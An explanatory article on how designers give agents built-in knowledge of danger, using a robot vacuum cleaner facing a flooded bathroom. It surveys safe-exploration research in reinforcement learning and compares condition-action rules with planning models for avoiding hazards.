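# Built-in knowledge of danger in agents: the robot vacuum cleaner and the flooded room

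## The example and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence and robotics, built-in knowledge of danger is information about possible damage that a machine has before it gains any experience. Designers supply it because a machine can't learn from a mistake that destroys it. A robot vacuum cleaner is a convenient example because its job is simple and water on the floor can ruin it.

Suppose a burst pipe floods the bathroom while the owner is out, and the robot reaches the bathroom door on its round. It could find out what water does by driving in, but it would short-circuit before it could use the information. If its designers had put that information into its software before it left the factory, along with some way to work out what driving in would do, it could turn round at the door.

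The scene is only an illustration, though researchers at Google have used a similar one. According to International Business Times, they ask in their paper on AI safety problems how to prevent a cleaning robot from falling off the roof or sticking a wet mop in an electric socket.

### The terms, applied to the robot

An *agent* is a system that senses its surroundings and chooses actions. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig treat the word as a tool for analysing systems. They note that a pocket calculator could be described as an agent, but that this would not help us understand it. Calling a vacuum cleaner an agent therefore does not imply that it has a mind, and neither does saying that it "knows" something. The robot knows that water is dangerous if its software holds that information and the information affects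 what it does.

Russell and Norvig's textbook uses a vacuum cleaner as a running example. It works in a world of two squares, A and B. Its sensors detect which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. Nothing in this world can hurt it, so the flooded room example has to add a hazard.

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, for example that the robot is in the hall and in working order, its battery is at 60 per cent, and the bathroom is flooded. If the robot's states held only its position and the dirt, as in the two-square world, a dry bathroom and a flooded one would be the same state, and the robot's choices could not depend on the difference. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto deliberately set aside the problem of constructing the state.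 They assume that another part of the system supplies it, and concentrate on what to do with it. A real robot needs some source for the information that the bathroom is flooded.

An *action* is something the agent can do, such as entering the bathroom or returning to the dock. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after acting, and *reinforcement learning* is learning from rewards which actions to take. Sutton and Barto distinguish the immediate reward from *value*, which is roughly the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards. Most of the loss from a flood is in value. A working robot in the hall can expect years of rewards for cleaning rooms, and it loses them all if it enters the bathroom and breaks, whatever the reward for cleaning that room would have been.

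Somebody also has to decide what the reward measures, and Russell and Norvig show how easily that goes wrong. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for the dirt it picks up can score best by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. They prefer to reward clean floors, but that reward doesn't cover water either.

An *action model* describes what each action requires and what it changes. Given a state and an action, it predicts the next state, and often the reward too. Planning, in Sutton and Barto's sense, is deciding what to do by considering possible future situations before living through them. For the robot, the entry for "enter the bathroom" might run as follows: the door must be open and the robot in working order; afterwards the robot is in the bathroom; if the floor is flooded, the robot is probably broken. Strike out the last clause and the robot still plans perfectly well. It predicts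 a clean bathroom and drives in. (A flat ban on wet rooms would keep it out with no prediction at all, which is simpler but has drawbacks of its own.)

*Prior knowledge* is everything the agent knows, from any source, before its own first experience. *Hand-coded knowledge* is the part that a person wrote down as a rule, a model, a penalty or a constraint. The clause about the flooded floor is hand-coded if an engineer typed it in.

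The remaining terms come from safety engineering, and people often use them interchangeably. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines them separately. *Harm* is damage to people's health, property or the environment, so a ruined robot counts even if nobody gets hurt. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, so the water on the bathroom floor is a hazard even if the robot never goes near it. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity.

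ISO/IEC break the probability down further into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting that harm. In the bathroom, these correspond to whether the robot goes in, whether water reaches the electronics, and whether somebody switches the machine off and dries it in time. Knowledge of the danger reduces exposure by keeping the robot out of the water, which remains just as damaging.

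### What water does to the machine

Water damages electronics mainly by conducting electricity. Tap water contains dissolved minerals, so a film of it across a circuit board creates unintended paths for current, and the resulting short circuit can burn out components. Ecovacs' *Can You Vacuum Water Without Damaging Your Vacuum?*, a page about vacuum cleaners in general, lists the motor, filters, wiring and circuit board among the parts that water can reach, and warns of sparks and electric shock. A robot vacuum carries its own power supply (a 14.4-volt lithium-ion battery in Roborock's Saros 20), so it cannot be unplugged while it sits in a puddle.

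Makers fairly uniformly advise against using robot vacuums on wet floors. AEG says in *Can I use the robotic vacuum cleaner on wet surfaces or in the bathroom?* that its Pure i9 and RX9 robots are not waterproof and can be used in a bathroom only if the floor is dry. Ecovacs answers no to *Can DEEBOT clean up water from the kitchen or bathroom floor?* *Notes Before Cleaning*, part of a manual for a Yeedi robot, comes closest to describing a flooded room when it warns against use on surfaces "with standing water".

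The Saros 20 is the most instructive of these machines because it mops. Its dock connects to the household plumbing and refills the robot with water, yet Roborock tells owners to keep the floor free of water to prevent water damage. A robot designed to spread small, controlled amounts of water can still be vulnerable to water already on the floor.

On the page *Robotic vacuum sucked up water*, AEG offers only one remedy, a new motor fitted by an authorised service centre, and adds that the warranty does not cover it. In *What to do if RoboVac Goes over Pet Poop or Water?*, Eufy advises owners to dry the robot, take out the battery to look for water around it, and then charge the robot for at least six hours. Wyze's first instruction in *Oops! My robot vacuum accidentally vacuumed a wet surface* is to switch the machine off immediately. The advice from Eufy and Wyze implies that a wet robot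 can sometimes be saved, but it assumes the owner is nearby, and the owner of the flooded bathroom is out.

The danger also depends on the model. Dyson advertises a wet-and-dry robot, the Spot+Scrub Ai, whose movement adjusts to large liquid spills, though these presumably involve less water than a burst pipe. "Water breaks the robot" is therefore true only of particular robots and has to be revised when the hardware changes. All of this information comes from manufacturers, who have an interest in selling the machines and limiting warranty costs. Their pages support the claim that water on the floor can destroy an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner, but none gives a failure rate.

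Nearly all of these warnings are written for the owner. Among the ways of reducing risk, ISO/IEC rank first a design that removes the hazard or reduces the risk from the start, followed by guards and protective devices. They rank information for users last because users might not follow it. A fully sealed robot would belong at the top of that ranking. A robot that detects water and stays out falls somewhere in the middle, but unlike the printed manual, it works when nobody is at home.

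### The figures

The numbers in the worked example below are invented and do not describe any actual product. They are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Quantity | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Reward for cleaning a room | 10 points |
| Chance that entering a flooded room breaks the robot for good | 9 in 10 |
| Future cleaning that a broken robot loses | 1,000 points |
| Room visits that meet a flood | 1 in 1,000 |

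The loss of 1,000 points represents the hundred rooms the robot would otherwise have cleaned. The flood rate is almost certainly too high for a real house, because a robot that cleans five rooms a day would meet a flood about every 200 days. A lower rate would make floods harder to learn about but no less destructive.

With these figures, a robot that enters every room has a 9 in 10,000 chance of breaking on any one visit (1 in 1,000 multiplied by 9 in 10). If the room is flooded, the chance of breaking on entry is 9 in 10, a thousand times higher. The severity is 1,000 points in both cases. A robot that cannot tell whether a room is flooded can use only the 9 in 10,000 figure.

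### Prior knowledge and autonomy in the textbooks

Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that selects the action it can expect to score best, given what it has perceived so far and whatever built-in knowledge it has. Under this definition, a rational action can still end badly. They imagine a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that falls off an airliner. He acted rationally, because nothing he knew or could see gave him reason to expect it. By the same standard, a robot with no information about water behaves rationally when it drives into the flood. Better reasoning would not have saved it without that information.

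In their second street example, a rational agent looks before it crosses a busy road because looking improves its prospects. A pedestrian does this because she already knows what a truck would do to her. The robot could also look into the bathroom before entering, but a camera image of a wet floor is no help if the robot has no information connecting wet floors with damage.

In *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of their textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth reach a similar conclusion by listing the five things that an agent's behaviour can depend on: prior knowledge, stimuli from the environment, past experience, goals or preferences, and the actions the agent can carry out. Anything that affects none of these cannot affect what the agent does. A new robot has no past experience, it senses a shiny floor, and its goal is clean rooms. The danger cannot affect its decision unless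 someone has given it the goal of not breaking and the prior knowledge that water can break it.

*Prototypical Applications* lists the knowledge a designer supplies to a delivery and helping robot: the robot's own capabilities, the objects it may meet and have to tell apart, what requests mean, and perhaps its surroundings, for instance as a map. Danger has no entry of its own, although the paper describes a stairway in the robot's building as potentially hazardous to it. Knowledge about floods would have to be spread over several entries. The fact that the robot is not waterproof belongs under its capabilities, and the difference between wet and dry floor belongs under things to tell apart. Under past experience, the paper includes breaking objects, with the comment that such experiences will "hopefully" be limited. A robot can become more careful with cups after breaking several, but it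 cannot learn this way from an accident that destroys it.

Russell and Norvig write that an agent "lacks autonomy" to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own percepts, meaning what its sensors deliver. They think a rational agent should be autonomous, and they illustrate the alternative with insects. A dung beetle that loses its ball of dung on the way to the nest still goes through the motions of plugging the entrance with it. The sphex wasp follows a plan built in by evolution and cannot learn that the plan is failing. She drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to fetch the caterpillar. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and checks the burrow again, and she will do so dozens of times.

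Russell and Norvig still think it reasonable to give an artificial agent some initial knowledge as well as an ability to learn, because an agent with little or no experience would otherwise have to act at random. Evolution similarly gives animals enough built-in reflexes "to survive long enough to learn for themselves". Autonomy in their sense comes in degrees, so a robot can depend wholly on its designers for what it knows about water while it learns for itself where the dirt collects.

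They also expect that, after enough experience, a rational agent's behaviour can become effectively independent of its built-in knowledge. This is plausible for dirt but doubtful for floods, because a robot that stays out of flooded rooms gathers no experience of being in one. After ten thousand dry rooms, its knowledge of what water would do to it is still exactly what the designers put in, including any mistakes. If the designers confused polished tiles with standing water, the robot will go on avoiding a dry kitchen, and nothing it learns by staying out will correct the mistake.

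## Why a robot cannot learn this danger by trying it

A new robot cannot learn to avoid a flooded bathroom by driving into it if the water leaves it in an *irrecoverable* state, one from which nothing it does will return it to normal operation. This argument assumes that learning by trial means entering a state to see what happens there, and that a robot with no information about irrecoverable states cannot tell them from safe ones. If so, a robot that keeps out of the water on its first encounter either is lucky or has information that did not come from its own trials.

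The argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute a premise. It is hard to deny that water can leave a robot in a state it cannot recover from, at least while the owner is out. The rest of the argument is easier to dispute, because a robot can get information about a room it has never entered, perhaps from a simulator, other robots, a person or the floor nearby.

### Four doors

Suppose a hall has four doors and the room behind one of them is always flooded. The robot mostly goes where cleaning has paid best so far, but in 10 per cent of its choices it picks a door at random, in case it has missed something better. Researchers call this *ε-greedy* exploration, where ε (here 0.1) is the share of random choices. To be generous, assume that the robot always avoids the flooded door when it is not choosing at random. A flooded room breaks it for good 9 times in 10, as before, so on any one choice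 it breaks with probability

0.1 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.0225, or 2.25 per cent.

The chance of surviving *n* choices is 0.9775 to the power *n*. Half the robots have broken by the 31st choice. About 10 per cent survive 100 choices, which take 20 days at five rooms a day.

The generous assumption includes knowledge the robot cannot have yet. A robot with no information would have to choose every door at random. Each choice would carry a 22.5 per cent chance of breaking it, and about 8 per cent of such robots would survive ten choices.

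The surviving robots would also learn the wrong lesson. One robot in ten drives into the flooded room and comes out working, and its memory then holds a visit to a wet room that went well. Working robots have only good visits to wet rooms in memory, because the robots whose visits went badly no longer work. A robot that judged water by averaging its own experience would conclude that water is harmless.

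An obvious fix is to explore less over time. The table compares the constant exploration rate with two that decrease, where *n* is the number of the current choice.

| Chance that choice *n* is random | Survive 100 choices | Survive 10,000 choices | Random choices planned in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 per cent | 10% | almost none | 1,000 |
| 1/*n* | 30% | 11% | about 10 |
| 1/*n*² | 67% | 67% | fewer than 2 |

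At the 1/*n* rate the robot still breaks eventually, because its chance of survival falls towards zero. At the 1/*n*² rate two thirds of the robots never break, but on average they only ever make fewer than two random choices, too few to look behind four doors. A robot without outside information can stay safe only by giving up most of the benefit of exploration.

### States with no way back

In the hall with four doors, danger begins at the moment of entry, but often it begins earlier. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, analyses this problem for industrial plants, where a learning controller could damage expensive machinery. The paper calls a transition from one state to the next *fatal* if its reward falls below a chosen safety threshold. A state is *supercritical* if nothing the controller does from there on can guarantee that it avoids a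 fatal transition. A state is *critical* if the controller can still guarantee this, but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. All remaining states are *safe*.

For the vacuum cleaner, driving into the water is the fatal transition. A robot sliding across soapy tiles towards the water with no grip is in a supercritical state, even though it is still dry. At the bathroom door it is in a critical state, because it can either turn round or drive in. In the middle of the hall it is safe.

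The sliding robot is hard to teach by trial and error because its rewards have not yet dropped. Hans and colleagues built a simulated gas turbine with the same problem. More fuel gives more power, but it can also make the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. Many states in the simulation have acceptable current rewards but lead inevitably to a fatal transition, and by the time the reward drops, it is too late to avoid it.

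They note that ε-greedy exploration and similar methods are unsafe because a random choice always has some chance of being fatal. Their alternative requires a safe starting state, a *safety function* and a *backup policy*. The safety function estimates, before each action, the worst reward that would follow. The backup policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) returns the system to familiar states when it reaches an unfamiliar one. They concede that engineers would struggle to specify a safety function in advance, so their program learns it from data collected during exploration.

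Both programs started with some prior knowledge. In one experiment the backup policy was a controller written beforehand, and in the other the program learned it from a teacher's short run of 324 transitions. Both experiments stayed safe, and the resulting data supported control policies with average rewards between 1.132 and 1.166, out of a possible 1.166. The program that learned from the teacher explored less because it ruled out some actions too early.

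Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, criticize this approach because it relies on a best estimate of how the system behaves and ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. They start from *ergodicity*, the property that an agent can get from any state to any other if it acts suitably, and so can eventually undo any mistake. They write that most exploration methods assume ergodicity, but that most physical systems lack it because they would break before the agent had explored much.

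They therefore require the agent to preserve its ability to return. A policy is *δ-safe* if, whenever somebody recalls the agent, it can get back to its home state with probability at least δ. Their example is a robot helicopter that can still land when its operators end the experiment. In the hall with four doors, a robot that tries one door at random gets home with probability 77.5 per cent, so any δ above 0.775 would rule out the trip. If floods are rarer, as in the earlier figures (1 room visit in 1,000), a single visit is 99.91 per cent safe, but over 1,000 visits the chance of still being able to return falls to about 41 per cent. Safety therefore depends on the number of visits as well, which fits their observation that it belongs to whole policies and cannot always be assigned to single states or actions.

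Another of their counter-examples shows why averages mislead. Translated to the bathroom, it might concern a door sill that the robot can certainly drive down from. The robot considers it equally likely that the sill is low enough to climb back over or too high. Either the first attempt to climb back will work or none ever will, so the robot has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck. Averaging the two possibilities wrongly suggests that each attempt works half the time, and so that enough attempts will surely succeed.

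Protecting the way home properly is computationally hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that even deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Nobody knows a method that solves all large cases of such problems in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. The difficulty seems to come from the uncertainty. If the robot knew its floor plan exactly, finding a way home would be ordinary planning, but here one return plan has to serve for every floor plan the robot has not ruled out. Moldovan and Abbeel instead compute a cautious lower bound on the chance of return and require that bound to exceed δ. This method is provably safe but may miss some safe exploration. They ran it on grids of up to 50 by 100 squares. The guarantee holds relative to the agent's initial beliefs about how the world might work, which somebody has to supply.

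### Exploring enough to become optimal

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a much more general result about agents that are *asymptotically optimal*. In any environment a computer could simulate, such an agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. The paper shows that, under one assumption about the real environment, an agent like this ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

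The proof relies on a "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose that the agent tries some behaviour, such as driving into the bathroom and staying there for a minute, seven times and then never again. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has observed so far, but in which the eighth attempt brings maximal reward for ever. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment therefore has to make the eighth attempt, and by the same reasoning the ninth. It ends up trying every behaviour infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If one of those behaviours destroys it with probability at least some fixed ε each time, its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. The same arithmetic applied to ε-greedy exploration in the example of the four doors, but here the optimality requirement itself forces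 the repeated attempts.

The "No Heaven" assumption is that the real environment does not offer near-maximal rewards forever, since an agent that had found such rewards could reasonably stop exploring. The paper adds that the result holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption. An agent is "incapacitated" if it escapes destruction only because it no longer has the opportunity to be destroyed, as a vacuum cleaner would if it got permanently stuck under a sofa. A weaker form of optimality, in which the shortfall vanishes only on average over time, leads to a slightly weaker version of the same conclusion.

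The optimality standard compares an agent with the best that any agent could do from its present situation. Even a broken robot in a flooded bathroom meets this standard, because no action available to it would get more reward.

The theorem does not establish when the robot will make the attempt that destroys it, and a vacuum cleaner that lasts five years may never get that far. Its designers also would not ask for optimality in every computable environment. They would rightly dismiss a world in which the eighth soaking brings endless reward. But dismissing it takes prior knowledge, and the theorem applies only to agents that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance.

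Cohen and colleagues point to AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward given its initial beliefs and may decide at some point that further exploration is not worth the risk. In their simplified example, an agent can collect half a point per step or test an alternative that might give a full point from some unknown step onwards. Testing once at the start raises its expected score from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed test at step 100, another test is no longer worthwhile. How much such an agent explores depends on its initial beliefs. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

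### Simulators and other robots

A simulated robot can drive into simulated water a thousand times, and its designers can restart it each time, so learning by trial doesn't require the physical robot to enter the dangerous state. This works only if the simulator includes water that damages the robot. Robots trained in a simulator with walls, furniture and dirt but no short circuits would drive straight into the flood. Somebody has to specify in the simulator what water does, which is the same clause that was missing from the robot's action model.

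A better objection is that a robot could learn from other robots' experience, which doesn't require anyone to know about water beforehand. With the invented figures, a fleet of 10,000 robots that each clean five rooms a day would meet 50 floods and lose 45 machines daily. Within a week the manufacturer would have plenty of evidence and some 300 broken robots, though it would need a record of what their sensors registered before they failed. A robot built the following month could leave the factory knowing about floods. That robot would have prior knowledge, but the fleet as a whole would have learned by trial.

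*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2026) starts from a cautious policy that performs poorly but safely, derived from either a simulator or previously recorded data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, then lets a bolder policy drive the real machine. Before each action, SOOPER adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the machine took that action and then returned to the cautious policy. When the total reaches a fixed safety budget, the cautious policy takes over, much as a shield replaces actions that break a safety rule. The bolder policy trains in a learned model of the world, where a run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to step in, so training favors routes that are both better and safe.

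Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within its budget in every training episode with high probability, and that its performance approaches the best achievable within that budget. The proof assumes that the machine's behaviour changes smoothly, at known maximum rates, and that the cautious policy is safe under every model the initial knowledge allows. In simulation, they trained the cautious policies on deliberately wrong physics and then continued training on the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within its limits throughout five tasks and matched or beat every rival that also did. On a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres, SOOPER earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the safety limit in all five repetitions.

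The race car results are encouraging, but the budget limits only the expected cost. If breaking the robot counts as a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, the method permits about one broken robot in every hundred episodes (ignoring discounting). Training also runs in episodes, and the machine returns to a starting position after each one. Wendl and colleagues say that both constraining particular states and learning in one continuous run without resets remain open problems. If a household robot drives into a flood while nobody is home, no one can reset it.

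### Asking a person

A person who knows the danger can also keep the robot out of it during training. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that relies on such a person and never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough from exploring, it hands control to a mentor and watches. Otherwise, it takes the action that is best according to its current beliefs. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of it handing over control falls to zero.

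Mentee was tested on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. Some squares gave a reward of 1 three times in four, while others were traps that took away 30 points per step for ever. The mentor had the locations of the traps and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps, and all its information about traps came from the mentor.

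Mentee's guarantee covers only its exploration. Cohen and colleagues warn that Mentee may still generalise badly and destroy itself while doing what it believes to be best. Floods make this worse because they are rare. If an owner steered the vacuum cleaner through five rooms a day for its first two weeks, the chance of meeting at least one flood would be about 7 per cent. In most homes, the robot would see the owner enter every room during that time and might reasonably infer that it should always do the same.

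An agent can learn about events that have not happened from imagined examples. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes ReQueST, a DeepMind method in which a program generates imagined behaviour and a person judges it. A neural network learns to predict the person's scores. To generate the behaviour, the program needs one model that produces starting situations and another that predicts the result of each action. It generates four kinds of behaviour: those whose reward it is least sure about, those it predicts will score best, those it predicts will score worst, and those least like anything it has generated before. The predicted high scorers help the person find mistakes in what the program has learned to value, and the predicted low scorers let the person mark unsafe states. The agent starts to act only when the person is satisfied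 with the predicted scores, and it plans ahead using the same model of what each action leads to.

In a simple navigation task, the agent started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner, next to a trap, during testing. Agents that learned from real visits found the goal quickly in training, stopped exploring and never learned about the trap. With ReQueST, the crash rate in testing fell from about 90 per cent to zero as the number of questions grew, though the agent still reached the goal in only some 60 to 80 per cent of runs. ReQueST also clearly outscored the alternatives in a car racing game. The users in these tests were all simulated, and Leike and Reddy say they have shown the method only in simulated settings with fairly simple physics.

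ReQueST comes closest to refuting the argument, since the agent learns about unsafe states that nobody has visited. But its knowledge comes from a person who already knows what is dangerous and from a predictive model trained on earlier data, either random behaviour or safe demonstrations by an expert. A model trained only on data from dry rooms would probably not produce an imagined flood for the person to reject, and random behaviour that included floods would have destroyed some robots. The model does not have to predict the short circuit, though, because most people would give a low score to an image of the robot standing in water.

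### Evidence from nearby

People often learn dangerous skills by themselves, in small steps. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice with a model helicopter who lifts it just off the ground, puts it down again, and stays low enough that it will land safely if switched off. A robot might likewise approach the bathroom slowly and stop where the floor becomes damp. This challenges the premise that an uninformed agent cannot tell dangerous states from safe ones.

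Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, set out what makes it work. Their algorithm starts from a set of states that it knows to be safe and extends the set outwards. Each state has a safety value, which must stay above a threshold *h*. The algorithm does not know these values in advance, but it does know the greatest rate *L* at which they can change with distance. If the value at a known place *s*′ is at least *l*, then a place *s* at distance *d* is safe whenever

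*l* − *L* × *d* ≥ *h*.

For example, if a spot in the hall is 6 points above the threshold and the value can fall by at most 2 points per metre, everything within 3 metres is safe. The robot can drive to the edge of that area, measure again and extend it. It must also be able to get to each new place and back through safe places. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses nearby measurements to estimate the values at unvisited places and the uncertainty of each estimate. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm never enters an unsafe state and still explores everything it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy.

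They tested it on terrain data from Mars, with a simulated rover that could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. On an area of 120 by 70 metres, it explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable ground without attempting an unsafe move. The rover soon got stuck when it did not check for a way back, and it drove over the edge of a crater when the safety limit was removed. These runs used a smaller safety margin than the proof requires, and the researchers had to tune the model to the terrain.

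This method relies on a lot of prior knowledge: a safe place to start, a known effect for each movement, a sensor for the danger, and the assumption that danger changes gradually. Turchetta and colleagues say that the task is impossible without any prior knowledge of the safety values, for example when those values jump suddenly. A flooded bathroom may well have such a jump. If a door sill holds back the water, the hall is dry right up to the sill. If water seeps out under the door, the method is much more likely to work, provided that the robot can measure dampness and someone has told it to do so.

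Wheels also slip, which the Mars study left out. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of exploration to robots whose movements have partly random results. The method assumes that the probabilities of those results are known but the unsafe places are not. Before the robot heads for a new place, it checks every place where it might end up instead. In the version for grids, it also checks that it could get back from each of them. The table compares the method's simulation results with those of an earlier method that treats movements as certain.

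| Test | Method | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 trials | Earlier method | 35% | 65% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous floor, 425 runs per method | Earlier method | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| | The same, less cautious when stuck | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| Pushing past unknown objects, 55 trials | Earlier method, adapted | 36.4% | 50.9% |
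| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, less noise assumed | 81.8% | 3.6% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, more noise assumed | 76.4% | 0% |

The grid result is impressive because the robot moved as intended only 35 per cent of the time. On a continuous floor, which is closer to a real one, the violation rate of 6.8 per cent is far below that of the earlier method but would still be very bad for floods, where each violation could destroy a robot. In nearly a quarter of those runs, the robot neither reached the goal nor broke the limit. Shinde and colleagues attribute the violations and failures mainly to poor settings in the statistical model. They also tested the method on a real robot arm that had to push its way between cans of different weights. It succeeded in both arrangements they show, but they compared it only with an arm that ignored safety. They list reliance on prior knowledge as a limitation,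 since someone must set the maximum rate of change and tune the model before the robot moves.

So the robot needs some information that its own trials did not supply, but this need not be a rule about water. A safe starting area, a cautious policy to fall back on and a limit on how fast danger can increase can all be specified without mentioning water. Cohen and colleagues list methods in which an agent asks for help when its situation is unfamiliar. A vacuum cleaner built that way might stop at the flooded door because a shiny, moving floor is new to it. It would probably also stop at a new rug, which someone could prevent by telling it that water is dangerous and rugs are not.

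## A ban on wet rooms compared with a model of what water does

Designers could build in the knowledge that water is dangerous by giving the robot a *condition-action rule*, which pairs a test with a response, such as "if the room is wet, do not enter." They could also put the reason into its action model, which would include the facts that water reaching live circuits causes a short circuit and that a shorted robot cannot move or clean. With the model, the robot has to predict where each plan would lead and draw for itself the conclusion that somebody already drew when writing the rule.

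The rule is easier to build and use than the model in almost every respect. A designer can write it in a minute, a tester can check it by wetting a floor, and the robot needs hardly any computing power to follow it. The case for the model therefore depends on situations where the rule gives the wrong answer.

### The model written out

In the notation that planning programs (*planners*) use, an action's requirements are its *preconditions* and the changes it makes are its *effects*. In the table, *r* stands for any room and *d* for any door.

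| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| leave(*r*, *d*) | in(*r*), joins(*d*, *r*), powered, not shorted | at(*d*), not in(*r*) |
| enter(*d*, *r*) | at(*d*), joins(*d*, *r*), open(*d*), powered, not shorted | in(*r*), not at(*d*); if flooded(*r*), then shorted |
| clean(*r*) | in(*r*), powered, not shorted | cleaned(*r*) |

The fact joins(*d*, *r*) means that door *d* belongs to room *r*. Nothing in the model forbids the robot to enter a flooded room. The danger appears only as a conditional effect of entering, which shorts the robot if the room is flooded, and "not shorted" is a precondition of every action the robot can take.

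Suppose the robot is in the hall of a flat and has to clean the bedroom. It can get there through the bathroom or through the study. All the doors are open, the bathroom is flooded and the other rooms are dry. If the planner happens to try the bathroom first, it makes these predictions:

| Step | Preconditions | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the hall by the bathroom door | Hold | At the bathroom door, in working order |
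| Enter the bathroom | Hold | In the bathroom, shorted |
| Leave the bathroom by the bedroom door | "Not shorted" fails | None |

Entering the bathroom is a legal step. The plan fails one step later, because leaving the bathroom requires a working robot and the previous step has broken it. The planner then backtracks to the hall in its search and tries the study door instead. The study is dry, so the conditional effect does not apply, and the robot can leave the study, enter the bedroom and clean it. This plan reaches the goal, and the planner finds it before the robot moves.

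A robot with the rule and a map could do just as well here by deleting the wet rooms from the map and looking for a route through the rest.

### Conditions that a plan must not disturb

The model also misses a case that the rule covers. Suppose the owner uses a phone app to send the robot to the bathroom, so that the goal is in(bathroom). The plan has two steps, leaving the hall and entering the bathroom, and it succeeds according to the model. It also destroys the robot, but this doesn't make the plan fail, because the robot still has no goal of not breaking and there is no third step for the damage to prevent.

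*The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposes a way to keep agents from doing damage while they carry out an order. Its examples are a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a program that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. Weld and Etzioni give the planner a list of conditions marked *dont-disturb*. If such a condition is true at the start, it must still be true after every step of the plan. These conditions override direct orders, so a robot with dont-disturb(not shorted) would not go to the flooded bathroom.

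Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of its effects with each dont-disturb condition. If it finds a conflict, it has four possible responses:

- It can *disavow* the effect if the effect was already true at the start. A robot that has already shorted cannot short itself again.
- It can *confront* a conditional effect by making sure that the condition is false when the action takes place. For the bathroom, this means getting the floor dry first, if the robot has any action that achieves that.
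- It can *evade* the conflict when the protected condition offers an alternative. Weld and Etzioni's file-deleting program has to ensure that every file either still exists or is on a backup tape, so it may delete a file after copying it. A vacuum cleaner might similarly have to keep a bucket either upright or empty.
- It can *refuse* the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

The check is quick because its running time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the condition. The conditions never contradict one another, because they only require the agent not to make things worse, and an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them.

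Weld and Etzioni add a weaker instruction, *restore*, for conditions that a plan may break temporarily but should repair before it ends. For example, a robot might push a door open and close it afterwards. The user's orders override *restore*, which works best where actions are easy to reverse and would be useless for a short circuit that the robot cannot undo.

### Five changes to the story

The next table compares the rule with the model as written above, plus dont-disturb(not shorted), in five variants of the flooded room example.

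| Variant | With the rule | With the model as written |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is waterproof | Stays out unnecessarily | Stays out unnecessarily |
| The room is dry, but the robot could knock over a full bucket | Goes in | Goes in |
| A puddle covers the only route to the charger | Stops until its battery is flat | Finds no plan, and its battery runs flat |
| The room is dry, but a washing machine is about to overflow | Goes in | Goes in |
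| The robot is switched off in a wet room | The rule does not apply | No action is possible, and no danger appears |

The model does no better than the rule in any of them. One reason is that it attaches the short circuit to the action of entering. If the water arrives while the robot is already in the room, the model predicts no damage. The original statement about water and live circuits was more general, and the designers can restore that generality with a law that applies at every moment:

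if in(*r*), flooded(*r*), powered and not sealed, then shorted.

This law covers the waterproof robot once someone records that the robot is sealed. A manufacturer could ship the same model of what water does with every machine and change only that fact. But adding an exception to the ban ("if the room is wet and the robot is not sealed, do not enter") would work equally well, so the waterproof robot alone is not a reason to prefer the model.

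The model needs to include where the bucket stands, that it is full, that a push tips it over, and that its contents flood the floor. The planner can then predict that if the robot cleans near the bucket, it will push it over, flood the room and short-circuit. If the model also divides the room into smaller areas, the planner can send the robot to clean everything except the area around the bucket. A designer could instead add a second rule against entering rooms with buckets, but that would also keep the robot out when the bucket is empty.

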